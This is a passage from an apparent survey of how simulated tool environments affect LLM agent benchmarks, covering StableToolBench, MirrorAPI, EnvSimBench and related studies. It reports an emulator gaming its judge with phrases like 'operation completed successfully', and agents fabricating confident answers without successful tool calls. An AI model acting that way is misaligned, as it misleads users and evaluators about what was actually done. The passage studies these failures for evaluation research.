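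By 12 February 2024 the cache held 164,980 entries. Of these, 28,388 came from ToolBench's own records, and the other 136,592 (83%) came from new experiments that Guo and colleagues ran when many of the real APIs no longer worked. A cache hit may therefore return an emulated response that the server saved earlier, rather than a response from a real tool.

The emulator is also biased towards success. Its prompt specifies an empty error field and a response of about 100 to 200 words with "rich information". If the example calls are mostly error messages, the prompt instructs the model to ignore them and produce something useful. This protects agents from false failures but makes false successes more likely. For example, an agent that requests a hotel for 31 February might receive a list of rooms, even though a real booking service would reject the date.

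Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, make the same criticism, that StableToolBench does not check arguments and answers invalid calls. They built a competing emulator, so they have an interest in the comparison, but StableToolBench's prompt supports their point. Careless agents benefit most from this flaw, so it can distort comparisons between agents as well as raise every score. Zhang and colleagues also object that StableToolBench ignores earlier calls when it answers a new one. This matters little for a weather lookup, but it would matter a great deal for the electricity payment described earlier.

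### Disabling tools on purpose

Guo and colleagues tested the server by disabling a random 0%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tools that still worked. Without the server, a call to a disabled tool returned a message that the API had given no useful information, and scores fell considerably as the share of disabled tools rose. With the server, calls to a disabled tool went straight to the emulator, and scores hardly changed. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by four of the eight agents in the second version.

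| Agent | 0% disabled | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023), chain of thought | 49.1 | 48.7 | 51.2 | 49.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023), depth-first search | 68.1 | 70.9 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, chain of thought | 60.8 | 62.8 | 64.2 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, depth-first search | 73.2 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 74.2 |

Across the eight agents, the change from 0% to 50% ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 1.7, with an average gain of 0.2. The two versions are not perfectly comparable, because the version without the server used only a group of single-tool tasks, while the version with the server averaged all six groups. However, the choice of tasks seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

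The experiment is good evidence that the server keeps average scores steady when tools disappear, but much weaker evidence that the scores are right. An emulator that answered every request with something plausible would also keep them steady. The judge assesses whether an answer appears to solve the task, so an invented temperature can earn the same credit as a real one. A steady average can also hide changes in individual tasks, with some switching from pass to fail and others from fail to pass.

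Guo and colleagues think the emulator only has to return a reasonable temperature, not the correct one, and they tested it by that standard. Three people compared real and emulated responses from 70 APIs and chose the one that looked more like real output. They could not reliably tell the two apart. They often called a tie, and otherwise leaned towards the emulated response. They also judged separately which response followed the documented format more accurately and which better fulfilled the request.

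This result looks far better than the one OpenAI's researchers first obtained, when a model mistook emulated trajectories for real ones in only 11.6% of pairs, but this test was easier. It used single responses, which have no earlier responses to contradict. The 70 APIs also all still worked, so the emulator may have had good examples to copy. If an API stopped working before anyone recorded a useful response, the emulator has only the documentation.

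In a smaller check, one person compared 50 emulated responses with the documentation and judged 90% reasonable, 6% unreasonable and 4% uncertain. Because the sample contained three unreasonable responses, the true rate could be from about 1% to 17%. A 6% rate would affect most runs of twenty emulated calls if errors were independent.

Guo and colleagues also checked whether the emulator gave the same response to different calls. They made five different calls to each of 60 APIs and found identical responses for only two. This rules out a server that returns the same text for every call, but it does not measure emulator noise, which would require making the same call several times.

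### Cache hits for familiar and unfamiliar agents

The cache keeps a score stable only if it contains the calls the agent makes. To measure this, Guo and colleagues ran eight agents with three versions of the cache. The first version held only ToolBench's own records, the second held 91.6% of the final entries, and the third held all of them.

| Agent | ToolBench records only | 91.6% of entries | Full cache |
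|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023), chain of thought | 11.7% | 36.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023), depth-first search | 11.6% | 34.5% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), chain of thought | 11.7% | 36.2% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), depth-first search | 11.7% | 35.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023), chain of thought | 11.8% | 35.1% | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023), depth-first search | 11.4% | 34.5% | 75.8% |
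| GPT-4 Turbo, chain of thought | 11.6% | 35.0% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, depth-first search | 11.8% | 34.5% | 77.8% |

About 97% of the first four agents' calls were cache hits because earlier runs of those agents had helped to fill the cache. Guo and colleagues consider the four newer agents' hit rates high enough to reduce instability significantly. But with depth-first search, the newer agents missed the cache on 22% to 24% of their calls, about eight times as often as the first four. Depth-first search tries more alternatives, which probably leads to more unusual calls.

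The middle column suggests that a new agent could have a much lower hit rate. The last 13,828 entries, only 8.4% of the cache, raised the hit rate from about 35% to between 76% and 97%. The size of a cache is therefore a poor guide to its coverage, which depends on whether somebody has already run similar agents on the same tasks.

With the first two versions of the cache, the newer agents' hit rates were almost the same as those of the older agents, and they rose steeply only with the last entries. One explanation is that different agents often make the same calls on the same tasks. Another is that the last entries included earlier runs by the newer agents. This is possible because the team last updated the cache on 12 February and measured the hit rates on 13 February by repeating its main experiments. In that case, 76% to 91% is too optimistic for an agent whose runs were never added to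 the cache, and 35% may be closer.

Differences in hit rate compound over a whole run. Suppose an agent makes ten calls, each independently a hit or a miss. At a 97% hit rate, about 74% of runs use only stored responses, compared with about 6% at 75.8% and almost none at 35%. Each missed call goes to a real API, which may have changed, or to the emulator, which may generate a new response.

A leaderboard that lists an old agent next to a new one may therefore compare them in different environments. It is hard to predict which agent this favors. The new agent receives more freshly generated responses, which creates more opportunities for contradiction, but the emulator's bias towards success could help it.

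Guo and colleagues acknowledged that the cache may not remain effective for new methods, and they planned to update it slowly. Researchers still use this kind of server with much newer models. *Notation Matters* (2026) describes the cache and GPT-4 emulator as "eliminating the reproducibility problems" of changing or retired APIs. This is true for cached calls, but the response to any other call still depends on an emulator. *From Relevance to Validity* (2026) tested agents including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 with the project's later server, MirrorAPI-Cache. The team made this emulator by further training a model on the cache data, according to *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025).

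### Why the order of testing matters

Saving every response makes later runs more consistent, but it lets one agent's run change the test for the next. Suppose a task asks for a train ticket under 60 dollars and the real ticket service is down. Agent A runs first, the emulator generates a made-up price of 40 dollars, and the server saves it. Agent B then makes the same call and gets the same price. If B had run first, the emulator might have generated 95 dollars instead, and neither agent would have found a ticket within budget.

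In this example the cache treats A and B equally, but every later run with the same cache reuses one random draw from the emulator, so the emulator's noise becomes a bias in all of those runs. The server also keeps returning the invented price after the real service recovers, because it checks the cache first.

Agents that make different calls are not tested on equal terms. A third agent, C, would get A's cached responses if it phrased its requests as A does, whereas an agent that phrased them differently would get new ones. Rerunning A causes a similar problem. The second run would reuse many responses from the first, so the two scores would probably agree more closely than if each run had started from the original cache. An evaluator could mistake this agreement for evidence that the environment adds little noise.

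THUNLP-MT describes saving as an optional setting in the released software that writes new responses to a separate folder. An evaluator can therefore avoid the problem by giving every agent the same original cache. The order of testing then no longer affects the cache's contents, but a call that misses the cache can still get a different response each time. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a later travel-planning benchmark, also fills its cache only before evaluation.

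### What the error bars measure

StableToolBench reports each score with a plus-or-minus figure. With depth-first search, for example, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 63.0 ± 1.1 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 60.6 ± 1.3. Guo and colleagues ran each agent once and had the judge score the resulting trajectories three times, so these figures reflect variation in the judge's scoring, not how much the scores might change if somebody repeated the whole test.

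If the agent, the environment and the judge vary independently, then

variance between repeated tests = agent variance + environment variance + judge variance

The published figures reflect only the last term, variation in the judge's scoring. The agent's calls and the server's responses are already fixed in the trajectory, so scoring it again cannot show how either would vary. On one group of tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 67.1 ± 0.0. The zero means that the judge reached the same total three times, though a new run could still give a different score.

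For all ten agents in the main results, the plus-or-minus figure on the average score matches the simple mean of the plus-or-minus figures for the six task groups. Random errors partly cancel when scores are averaged, so the figure on the average probably overstates the judge's variation. It also does not include variation from the agent or the environment.

The experiment with disabled tools gives a rough idea of the missing variation between runs. If disabling tools had no effect once the server was in place, the four scores for each agent amount to four separate runs. Their standard deviation, pooled over the eight agents, is about 1.4 points, and the largest gap between two runs of the same agent is 3.7 points. The difference between two agents that each ran once would then have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead of 2.4 points over GPT-4 Turbo could easily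 be chance.

The 1.4-point estimate combines variation from the agent, the tool responses and the judge, so it does not isolate emulator noise. A further experiment changed the emulator's version and temperature, but it has the same limitation because each agent again ran once per setting.

The error bars also leave out systematic errors by the judge, and running the same judge three times does little to reduce them. Guo and colleagues first scored their February 2024 runs with a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo. THUNLP-MT reports that the team then switched to the April release because the preview "may produce unstable evaluations". The scores of the eight GPT agents fell by between 2.5 and 12.6 points. With depth-first search, GPT-4 Turbo dropped from first place among the four GPT models to third, behind both versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. People checked a sample of 50 answers and found that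 GPT-4 Turbo had judged 74% of them correctly.

A later travel benchmark, *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), separates the two kinds of repetition. It scored the same trajectories three times to test the judge, and ran three complete trials with four models to test the whole system. The complete trials include variation from both the agent and the tools, but do not show how much comes from each.

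## MirrorAPI: comparing simulated tools with real ones

StableToolBench's server kept scores steady when tools disappeared, but the scores could still have been wrong. In 2025, the same team trained an emulator called MirrorAPI on recorded calls to real services, then ran the same agents with real and emulated tools (*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*).

### Training on recorded calls

The team downloaded the documentation of tools on RapidAPI and had GPT-4o write calls to them. Calls written directly from the documentation were simple and similar, so GPT-4o first generated a situation in which someone would need the API, at temperature 1.0 for variety, and then wrote a matching call at temperature 0.1. In one example, a content creator making a maths video for children needs voiceovers in several languages, and the matching call lists the languages a speech service supports.

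The team recorded the real responses and discarded most failed calls. It kept about 10,000 calls that failed because of missing or wrong parameters, so that the emulator would learn to reject invalid requests. It also removed responses that contradicted the documentation and had GPT-4o write extra pairs modelled on real ones, partly to add data for APIs with few examples. The final training set contains 95,272 pairs of requests and responses from 7,437 APIs.

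This makes the training data tidier than the services it came from. Real APIs time out and return responses their documentation does not mention, and MirrorAPI was trained on few examples of either. The team acknowledges that it did not address connection failures.

MirrorAPI itself is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters. It has two modes, and a tag in the system prompt switches between them:

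direct mode: response = M(documentation, call)

reasoning mode: explanation + response = M(documentation, call)

In reasoning mode, the model explains how the API probably works before it writes the response. OpenAI's o1-preview generated 44,440 such explanations for training. It received the real response to each call, with instructions not to reveal specific details from it. Direct mode is the default because it did slightly better on successful calls to unfamiliar APIs.

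Like StableToolBench's original emulator, MirrorAPI does not take the agent's earlier calls into account in either mode.

### Familiar and unfamiliar APIs

The team held back 600 real calls for testing, half to APIs in the training data and half to 49 APIs outside it. The table compares MirrorAPI in direct mode with GPT-4o, which had no special training. BLEU measures how much of the text matches the real response, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the rating, another GPT-4o model scored how well the response fits the documentation and the request, out of 10.

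| Test calls | BLEU, MirrorAPI | BLEU, GPT-4o | Rating, MirrorAPI | Rating, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen APIs, many training examples | 74.2 | 10.0 | 8.76 | 4.58 |
| Seen APIs, medium number | 80.0 | 12.4 | 8.63 | 4.76 |
| Seen APIs, few training examples | 86.3 | 14.8 | 8.74 | 3.92 |
| Unseen APIs, successful calls | 35.6 | 13.4 | 6.86 | 5.93 |
| Unseen APIs, failed calls | 89.9 | 10.7 | 8.28 | 2.06 |

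On successful calls, MirrorAPI's BLEU score falls from between 74 and 86 on seen APIs to 35.6 on unseen ones. Its score of 89.9 on failed calls probably reflects how repetitive error messages are. GPT-4o's rating of 2.06 on those calls suggests that it often produced false successes, inventing a successful response where the real API returned an error. Stronger reasoning did not prevent this, as o1-preview had the best rating of any model on successful calls to unseen APIs (7.67) but only 1.81 on the failed ones. The prompt may be partly responsible, since MirrorAPI's own direct-mode prompt includes an instruction to give an informative response "even if the input parameters are incorrect", and the other models may have received similar instructions.

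Another result suggests that 35.6 is not unusually low. On 200 real calls from StableToolBench's cache, MirrorAPI scored a BLEU of only 27.1. Further training on about 110,000 other cached calls produced MirrorAPI-Cache and raised the score to 84.9. High fidelity therefore seems to require examples close to the calls that agents will make. *ToolOmni* (2026) uses MirrorAPI only for calls with no recorded response, so the emulator has to answer the calls for which the least evidence is available.

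### What BLEU can show about a tool response

Researchers devised BLEU to compare machine translations with human ones. The version used here counts matching sequences of one to four words:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

p₁ is the share of single words in the emulated response that also occur in the real one, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on. The brevity penalty lowers the score if the emulated response is shorter than the real one.

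A high BLEU score shows that an emulator has reproduced an API's field names, layout and usual phrases, which agents' software often relies on. It is weak evidence that the important value is right. If a 20-word response matches the real one except for a wrong balance in the middle, the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences are 19/20, 17/19, 15/18 and 13/17, and the BLEU score is about 86. That is as high as MirrorAPI's best result on seen APIs, yet the error could make an agent refuse a payment it should have made. A response with every value correct but the fields in a different order would score lower.

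Some differences are also harmless. A real API called twice may return two different timestamps, so even a perfect emulator would not score 100. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) handles this by grading different kinds of content by different standards. Computed results and the contents of files that the agent has read must match exactly. Details of the environment that existed before the run, such as installed software versions, only have to be plausible, and timestamps only need a valid format and range. This is fairer than BLEU, although an invented starting balance can still pass if it is plausible.

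Even with this allowance, the best of the 16 models listed there as of June 2026, GPT-5.4, scored only 70.1 out of 100 on calls to tools that follow the Model Context Protocol. The Qwen Team's own large emulator, trained on real interactions, scored 68.2. Three judge models all ranked factual accuracy below format, consistency, realism and completeness.

Training an emulator to get higher ratings from a judge can also make its responses worse. The Qwen Team's emulator learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its rating without making the response more accurate. In an agent test, such a phrase could falsely indicate success. The team countered this partly with automatic checks for exact matches.

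### The same agents in three environments

Similarity scores do not measure how emulator errors affect agents, so the MirrorAPI team ran the same agents in three environments: one with the real APIs, one emulated by GPT-4o, and one emulated by MirrorAPI. Because every agent runs in every environment (a crossed design), a change in an agent's score between environments cannot come from comparing different agents.

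The existing StableToolBench tasks were unsuitable because many of their APIs no longer worked. The emulated versions always respond, so they would have had an unfair advantage. The team picked groups of two to five working APIs and had GPT-4o write queries that needed them. After removing unsolvable queries, the team ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the rest with real tools. GPT-4o then checked those trajectories for broken APIs, and the team dropped every query that involved one, which left 158.

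GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and ToolLLaMA attempted the tasks, each with chain of thought and separately with depth-first search, for a total of six agents. The team scored the agents on pass rate and answer completeness. Pass rate is based on GPT-4o's judgment of whether the agent solved the task. A smaller judge model scores answer completeness from only the query and the final answer, and it is instructed to assume that the information in the answer is accurate.

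On both measures, scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real tools, while scores with GPT-4o as the emulator were markedly lower. The team published the results as a bar chart without exact values, in which all pass rates are below 40%. GPT-4o might have been expected to make the tasks easier, because the original StableToolBench emulator, also a prompted OpenAI model, had a prompt that favoured success. Its responses may have lacked details that agents needed for their answers, but the team did not investigate the cause in this experiment.

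The match between MirrorAPI and the real tools is less exact than it looks in the chart. Each agent ran once per environment, and the error bars show only the variation from repeated judging. With 158 queries, a pass rate of 30% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a real difference of several points could go unnoticed. As in the original benchmark, similar averages can hide differences on individual tasks, and neither measure checks answers against correct values.

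MirrorAPI was probably also trained on most of the tools in the experiment. Its training data covers 7,437 of the 7,500 APIs in the full dataset. If the queries drew on the same pool, nearly all of them used APIs from the training data, where fidelity is highest. The experiment is therefore encouraging evidence for using an emulator on tools it was trained on, but it does not show that MirrorAPI can replace a tool that was absent from its training data.

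Removing queries with unavailable tools was necessary for a fair comparison, but it means that MirrorAPI was only shown to match real tools that worked. In ordinary use tools also fail, and some agents cope with this better than others. On StableToolBench with MirrorAPI-Cache, GPT-4o passed 32.0% of tasks with chain of thought and 30.9% with depth-first search. In older recorded runs with many broken tools, GPT-4 passed 14.3% and 18.5%, respectively, though the comparison is rough because the models differ. The team's explanation is that depth-first search gains less from its retries when fewer tools fail. If so, an emulator without failures would confound the evaluation by hiding a real advantage of one agent over another, even if all its responses were accurate.

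### Stable emulators that are wrong

The tool environment simulated by GPT-4o was stable in StableToolBench's sense, because none of its tools could disappear. However, it still produced scores that were too low, and repeating the test would not have corrected them.

Software testing provides the clearest evidence that stability and fidelity are separate. In *MIRAGE*, Zhang (2026) used a language model to simulate services such as payment and shipping in 110 test scenarios. A scenario passed the structural check if every status code, field name and data type matched the real service's. It passed the full check if the values the calling program reads were also acceptable.

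| Information given to the emulator | Structural check | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| The service's source code, the calling program and records of past traffic | 99% | 93% |
| The calling program and records of past traffic | 33% | 18% |

Zhang ran each setting three times for 14 pairs of programs and services at a temperature of 0.1. In 26 of the 28 combinations, the pass rate was identical in all three runs, and in the other two it differed by one scenario. An evaluator who looked only at repeatability would have trusted both emulators, even though the one without source code failed the full check in about four in five scenarios. For example, one of the payment services declines charges above 100 dollars, but an emulator not given this rule may approve a charge of 100.01 dollars in every run.

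A single example of a real response raised the structural pass rate from 33% to 77%, while a stronger model helped only slightly, so the missing information mattered more than the model's ability. This fits MirrorAPI's improvement after training on cached calls. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls the gap between prompted and specially trained emulators "one of the most consistent empirical findings in this field". Emulators written as ordinary code can also help. Those in *MCP-Persona* scored roughly three times as high on text similarity as a baseline that often returned generic errors.

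Plausible responses also do not guarantee that an emulator can replace a real tool in training. *GTM* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained agents with a small emulator whose responses averaged 89.4% on a judge's checks, then tested the agents with real tools. On a search tool similar to ones the emulator had seen, these agents scored 0.417, almost the same as the 0.424 of agents trained with the real tool. On an unfamiliar retrieval tool, they scored 0.341, compared with 0.417 for agents trained with the real tool. These experiments concern training rather than evaluation, but they show the same dependence on familiar tools.

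A more direct check is to take an agent's successful actions in an emulated environment and repeat them in the real one. *From Word to World* (2025) found that 91% to 96% of such runs also succeeded in the real environment across three structured text environments. In an open-ended setting with GPT-4o as the agent, only 56% did, though starting from real search results raised this to nearly 100%. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) compares the two environments separately for each run, and trains emulators to give responses that still support the action an agent took in the real environment. This training does not penalize an emulator for wording a response differently from the real one if the difference would not change what the agent does.

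### Fabricated results with simulated and real tools

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* also compared simulated tools with real ones, but for the narrower purpose of testing whether simulation changes how often agents fabricate tool use. The pilot defines fabrication as giving a confident answer without a single successful tool call. Four OpenAI models each attempted the same 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real web search, a Python interpreter, a calculator and file access, which gives 320 pairs of runs.

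| Model | Fabricated, simulated tools | Fabricated, real tools | Difference in points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 11.3% | +1.3 (−4.6 to 7.3) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.5% | 13.8% | +1.3 (−5.8 to 8.4) |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 6.2% | −2.5 (−7.7 to 2.1) |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.8% | 15.0% | −8.8 (−15.7 to −2.1) |
| All four | 13.8% | 11.6% | −2.2 (−5.3 to 0.6) |

For all four models together, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −5.6 to 1.2 points. Including zero is not enough to establish that the environments are equivalent, because a very small study could also fail to find a difference. The author therefore set an equivalence margin of 10 points in either direction before the test, then used two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out both a drop and a rise of more than 10 points. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% interval lies inside the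 margin, which it does for the combined result.

A margin of 10 points is wide when the measured rate is about 14%, because fabrication could fall by two thirds with real tools and the two rates would still count as equivalent. The interval is more informative, since it shows that a fall of more than about six points is unlikely.

GPT-4.1 did not meet the criterion. On nine tasks it fabricated only when the tools were simulated, and on two only when they were real. An exact test on those eleven tasks gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the difference could be chance, but a large effect for this model is also possible. The difference is hard to see in the combined figure because the other three models changed little.

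The tools also have limited influence on fabrication. In 23 of the 33 pairs whose results differed, the model called a tool in one run but not in the other, a choice it made before any tool had responded. The author attributes these cases to variation between runs. The simulated tools in the study's main experiments are ordinary programs with fixed outputs, so the pilot is at best indirect evidence about language models as emulators. The author states that the pilot does not validate the simulated tools for the experiments with corrupted arguments, which used different tasks and also included models from other companies.

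## EnvSimBench: how well models keep track of state

MirrorAPI does not use an agent's earlier calls, but an emulator of a bank must report what each call did and keep track of what it changed. EnvSimBench (Liu et al.) tests both abilities on 400 tool calls from 167 environments. Its correct answers come from running code rather than from a judge.

The environments are small Python programs from *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to write 191 of them. Each program stores its state in variables, and the programs offer about 19 tools on average. Liu and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini act as an agent in each program for up to 30 steps and recorded every call, its response, and the state before and after. They then selected 100 calls that change nothing, 20 of which fail, and 300 calls that make between one and twelve changes.

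### Simulating from history and from explicit state

Most emulators described so far work from history, meaning the earlier calls and responses in the run. EnvSimBench instead gives the model the exact state before the call and the source code of the tool:

from history: response = M(history, call)

from explicit state: (response, changes) = M(state, call, code)

new state = Apply(state, changes)

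The model lists each addition, modification or deletion, and ordinary code applies the list to the old state.

An emulator that works from history has to infer the state first. Its best possible inference is a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state that could have produced the history:

b(s) = P(state = s | history)

The probability of a response *o* then depends on all the states that remain possible:

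P(o | history, call) = Σ b(s) × P(o | s, call), summed over all states *s*

Suppose the history leaves an 80% chance that an account holds 416 dollars and a 20% chance that it holds 500. An emulator that samples from these probabilities reports 500 dollars in a fifth of runs, even if it applies the banking tool's rules perfectly. Some apparent emulator noise is therefore uncertainty about the state. EnvSimBench removes this source of variation by giving the model the state explicitly, so it measures only whether the model can work out the effect of a single call, which is the easier half of an emulator's job.

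### Two exact matches

Liu and colleagues give each prediction two scores. Message match is 1 if the predicted message is identical to the program's message, and 0 otherwise. State match is 1 if applying the predicted changes produces exactly the program's new state, and 0 otherwise.

One of the calls, `verify_otp`, checks a one-time password. The real program makes five changes: it marks the verification as done, records the time, updates the attempt record, marks the password as used and updates the session. None of the seven models predicted the resulting state correctly. Qwen3.5 predicted the right message and found all five fields, but its time was 34 seconds off, so it scores 1 for the message and 0 for the state. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 get the same scores for a more serious error, since they left out both the time and the fact that the verification had succeeded. GPT-5.4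 predicted a wrong message and no changes, so it scores 0 on both.

### Results by number of changes

The first four columns of figures show state match, grouped by the number of changes a call makes. The last column shows message match on the 300 calls that make at least one change.

| Model | No change | 1–2 changes | 3–6 changes | 7–12 changes | Message match, 1–12 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
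| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 22% | 8.5% | 4% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 46% | 17% | 24% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 40% | 17.5% | 26% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 48% | 17.5% | 18% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 40% | 12% | 16% | 12.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99% | 50% | 16% | 22% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 44% | 14% | 28% | 81.7% |

When nothing should change, the models are almost always right. Even in the smaller groups that make up the first column, the lowest state match is 97.5%, or one error in 40 calls. These calls inflate the overall scores of 32.5% to 42.3%, because an emulator that never changed anything would score 25%.

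Accuracy drops sharply when a call has to change state, which Liu and colleagues call the "state-change cliff". Only DeepSeek-V3.2 approaches zero in the group with the most changes, although they write that most models do. The other six score slightly or substantially higher with 7–12 changes than with 3–6. Many of the calls these six models got right repeat one simple change, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. `verify_otp` makes only five changes, but each requires separate reasoning.

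The group with 7–12 changes is also small and uneven, with 16 of its 50 calls making seven changes. Liu and colleagues therefore built a larger set, with 100 calls for each number of changes from 0 to 12. State match there was 53% to 81% for one change, 22% to 39% for two and 1% to 6% for five. It rose to between 6% and 24% for seven changes but never exceeded 10% for eight or more. When each number of changes is weighted equally, all seven models do worse with 7–12 changes than with 3–6. The decline is therefore real, though the kind of change matters as well as the number.

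Some errors are false failures, which the models produced even though they had the code and the state. In one call, the agent submitted three wildlife observations made more than eleven days apart. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates "within 1 minute", while Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected valid latitudes such as 38.75. In another call, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to complete a task because it was "already completed", although the state it had received listed the task as in progress.

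### A right message with a wrong state

An agent can react to a false failure, but a correct message paired with a wrong state gives it nothing to react to. Liu and colleagues counted this combination for every model except Qwen3.5 and found it was common in four of the six. When DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro got the state wrong on calls with five changes, the message was still exactly right in 73% to 90% of cases, depending on the model.

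Suppose an emulator confirms a one-time password but its stored state still lists the user as unverified. The agent reasonably moves on. Several calls later, a tool that requires verification rejects the agent's call, and the agent has to make sense of the contradiction. It may ask for another password, restart the task or give up, and a judge may blame it for any of these.

The agent may also never encounter the error. If no later call reads the wrong field, the run ends normally, and a script that inspects the final state marks a correct run as a failure. Records that a tool creates as a side effect are especially prone to error. When models got the state wrong on calls that should have made at least three changes, they omitted newly added items in 68% to 79% of the cases that required them. For example, no model correctly produced the log entry for a call that returns borrowed equipment.

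These figures apply most directly to emulators that store the state changes they predict. ToolEmu's emulator does not store them. After a wrong prediction about the state, its next response might still be right, because it depends on a history that includes the correct message. For an emulator like this, state match measures the risk of a later contradiction only indirectly.

### How much exact matching exaggerates

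Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the program's message on only three of 20 failed calls (15%), yet got the state right on all 20. In most of the mismatches that Liu and colleagues list, it returned the error text without the structure around it. For example, the program returned a success flag set to false and the error "Security not found", while Claude returned only "Security not found". An agent can understand either version, but software that checks the success flag might not. In another mismatch, Claude wrongly reported that a workout had been scheduled when the program had rejected it.

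Exact state matching can also be unfair because the models did not know when the program ran, so they could not predict the timestamps it stored. Among calls with at least three changes where a model got the state wrong, 23% to 28% involved a clock time or another value that only exists when the code runs. The share for GPT-5.4 was 28%. Even if those values were its only mistakes on those calls, excusing them would raise its state match on calls with three or more changes only from 19% to about 42%. In an agent test, an invented time would often be harmless, as long as later responses agreed with it.

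Word-overlap scores such as BLEU, by contrast, are too lenient. *MemWM* (2026) proposes extracting the facts from the predicted and real states and comparing them using a separate rule for each kind of field. For example, the score for a price depends on the relative error. Such a measure could distinguish a `verify_otp` time that is 34 seconds off from a missing verification.

The main results also come from models with extended reasoning turned off. An appendix repeats the test with reasoning on, and state match on calls that change something is still only 19.0% to 24.7%, compared with 10.0% to 23.0% with it off. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most, rising from 10% to 19%, while GPT-5.4 did not improve. Claude's message match on these calls rose from 12.0% to 60.7%, but its state match rose only from 17.3% to 19.7%, so most of its problem with messages was evidently separate from its difficulty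 with state.

Newer models have the same weakness, although the best is well ahead. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur et al., 2026) tested how well 20 models predict an environment's next response from the history alone, with the general-purpose models at high reasoning settings. The scoring accepts harmless differences in format, and a judge decides cases that code cannot settle. GPT-6 Astra got 49.6% of the 1,632 items right, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.1%. Average accuracy was 43.5% when the action changed nothing and 5.1% when it changed something it did not name, such as a total that depends on an edited entry. Refusals by four Claude models count as failures and lower these averages. Nearly all the items with indirect changes also have long histories, so the low score reflects both difficulties.

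### Errors over several calls

Each EnvSimBench call starts from the correct state, so an error on one call cannot affect another, as it can in a real run. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how quickly errors can accumulate over a run. GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 59.9% of the steps that changed the state of a text game. If errors were independent, the chance of getting ten such steps right would be 0.599^10, or about 0.6%.

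*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) measured whole sequences of calls directly. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the code of a small service, a record of earlier calls and a change to the code or the stored data. They then predicted the responses to 40 further calls, one at a time. The main score covers only the responses that the change affected.

| Earlier answers in the prompt | Exact responses, range over four models |
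|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54.3%–61.7% |
| The model's own predictions | 24.8%–33.2% |
| None | 23.2%–29.0% |

When the models built on their own predictions, they got all 40 responses right in at most 1.2% of scenarios. They did about as badly when they saw no earlier responses at all. Much of the drop may therefore come from losing the correct responses, which help reveal the state, rather than from being misled by wrong ones. An emulator in an agent test has no correct responses to look at, so the lower scores are more relevant.

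In a separate experiment, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a single wrong fact. Their paper, *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, describes inserting a false weekly loss of 5,000 dollars into the state of a simulated company. The accuracy of a model that fed each predicted state into its next prediction fell by 8 to 14 points at every horizon from one to ten steps, while an irrelevant false fact had almost no effect. The drop did not clearly grow at longer horizons. A model that predicted all the steps at once lost only 1.7 points on average, but an emulator cannot work that way because it does not have the agent's future actions.

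Errors do not always compound, however. In *From Word to World*, two emulators trained on tens of thousands of recorded runs stayed largely consistent with structured text environments over long interactions. In one of these environments, TextWorld, the emulators predicted only about 70% of single steps exactly. Yet when agents' actions in the two emulators were replayed in the real environment, they succeeded 92% and 88% as often as the agents did when working there directly. Many of the mismatches must have been harmless differences in wording, but multiplying single-step scores would count each one as a failure of the whole run. The emulators did worse in an online shop with open-ended searches, where the replayed actions succeeded only 67% and 76% as often.

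### A small specialised emulator

Liu and colleagues also trained their own emulator from Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. The training data contained 6,230 calls, including failed calls and calls that change nothing, and none came from the benchmark's 167 environments. Their emulator scored 45.3% on state match. The best scores among the seven large models were 42.3% without reasoning and 43.5% with it. Its message match was 79.5%, close to GLM-5's 80.5%.

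The small emulator's lead over the best large model without reasoning is 12 calls out of 400, which could be chance, and it comes entirely from simpler calls. The emulator got 58% of states right when a call made one or two changes, 23.5% with three to six, and 12% with seven or more, where six of the seven large models did better. Training still clearly helped, since the same small model got 29.5% right overall before it.

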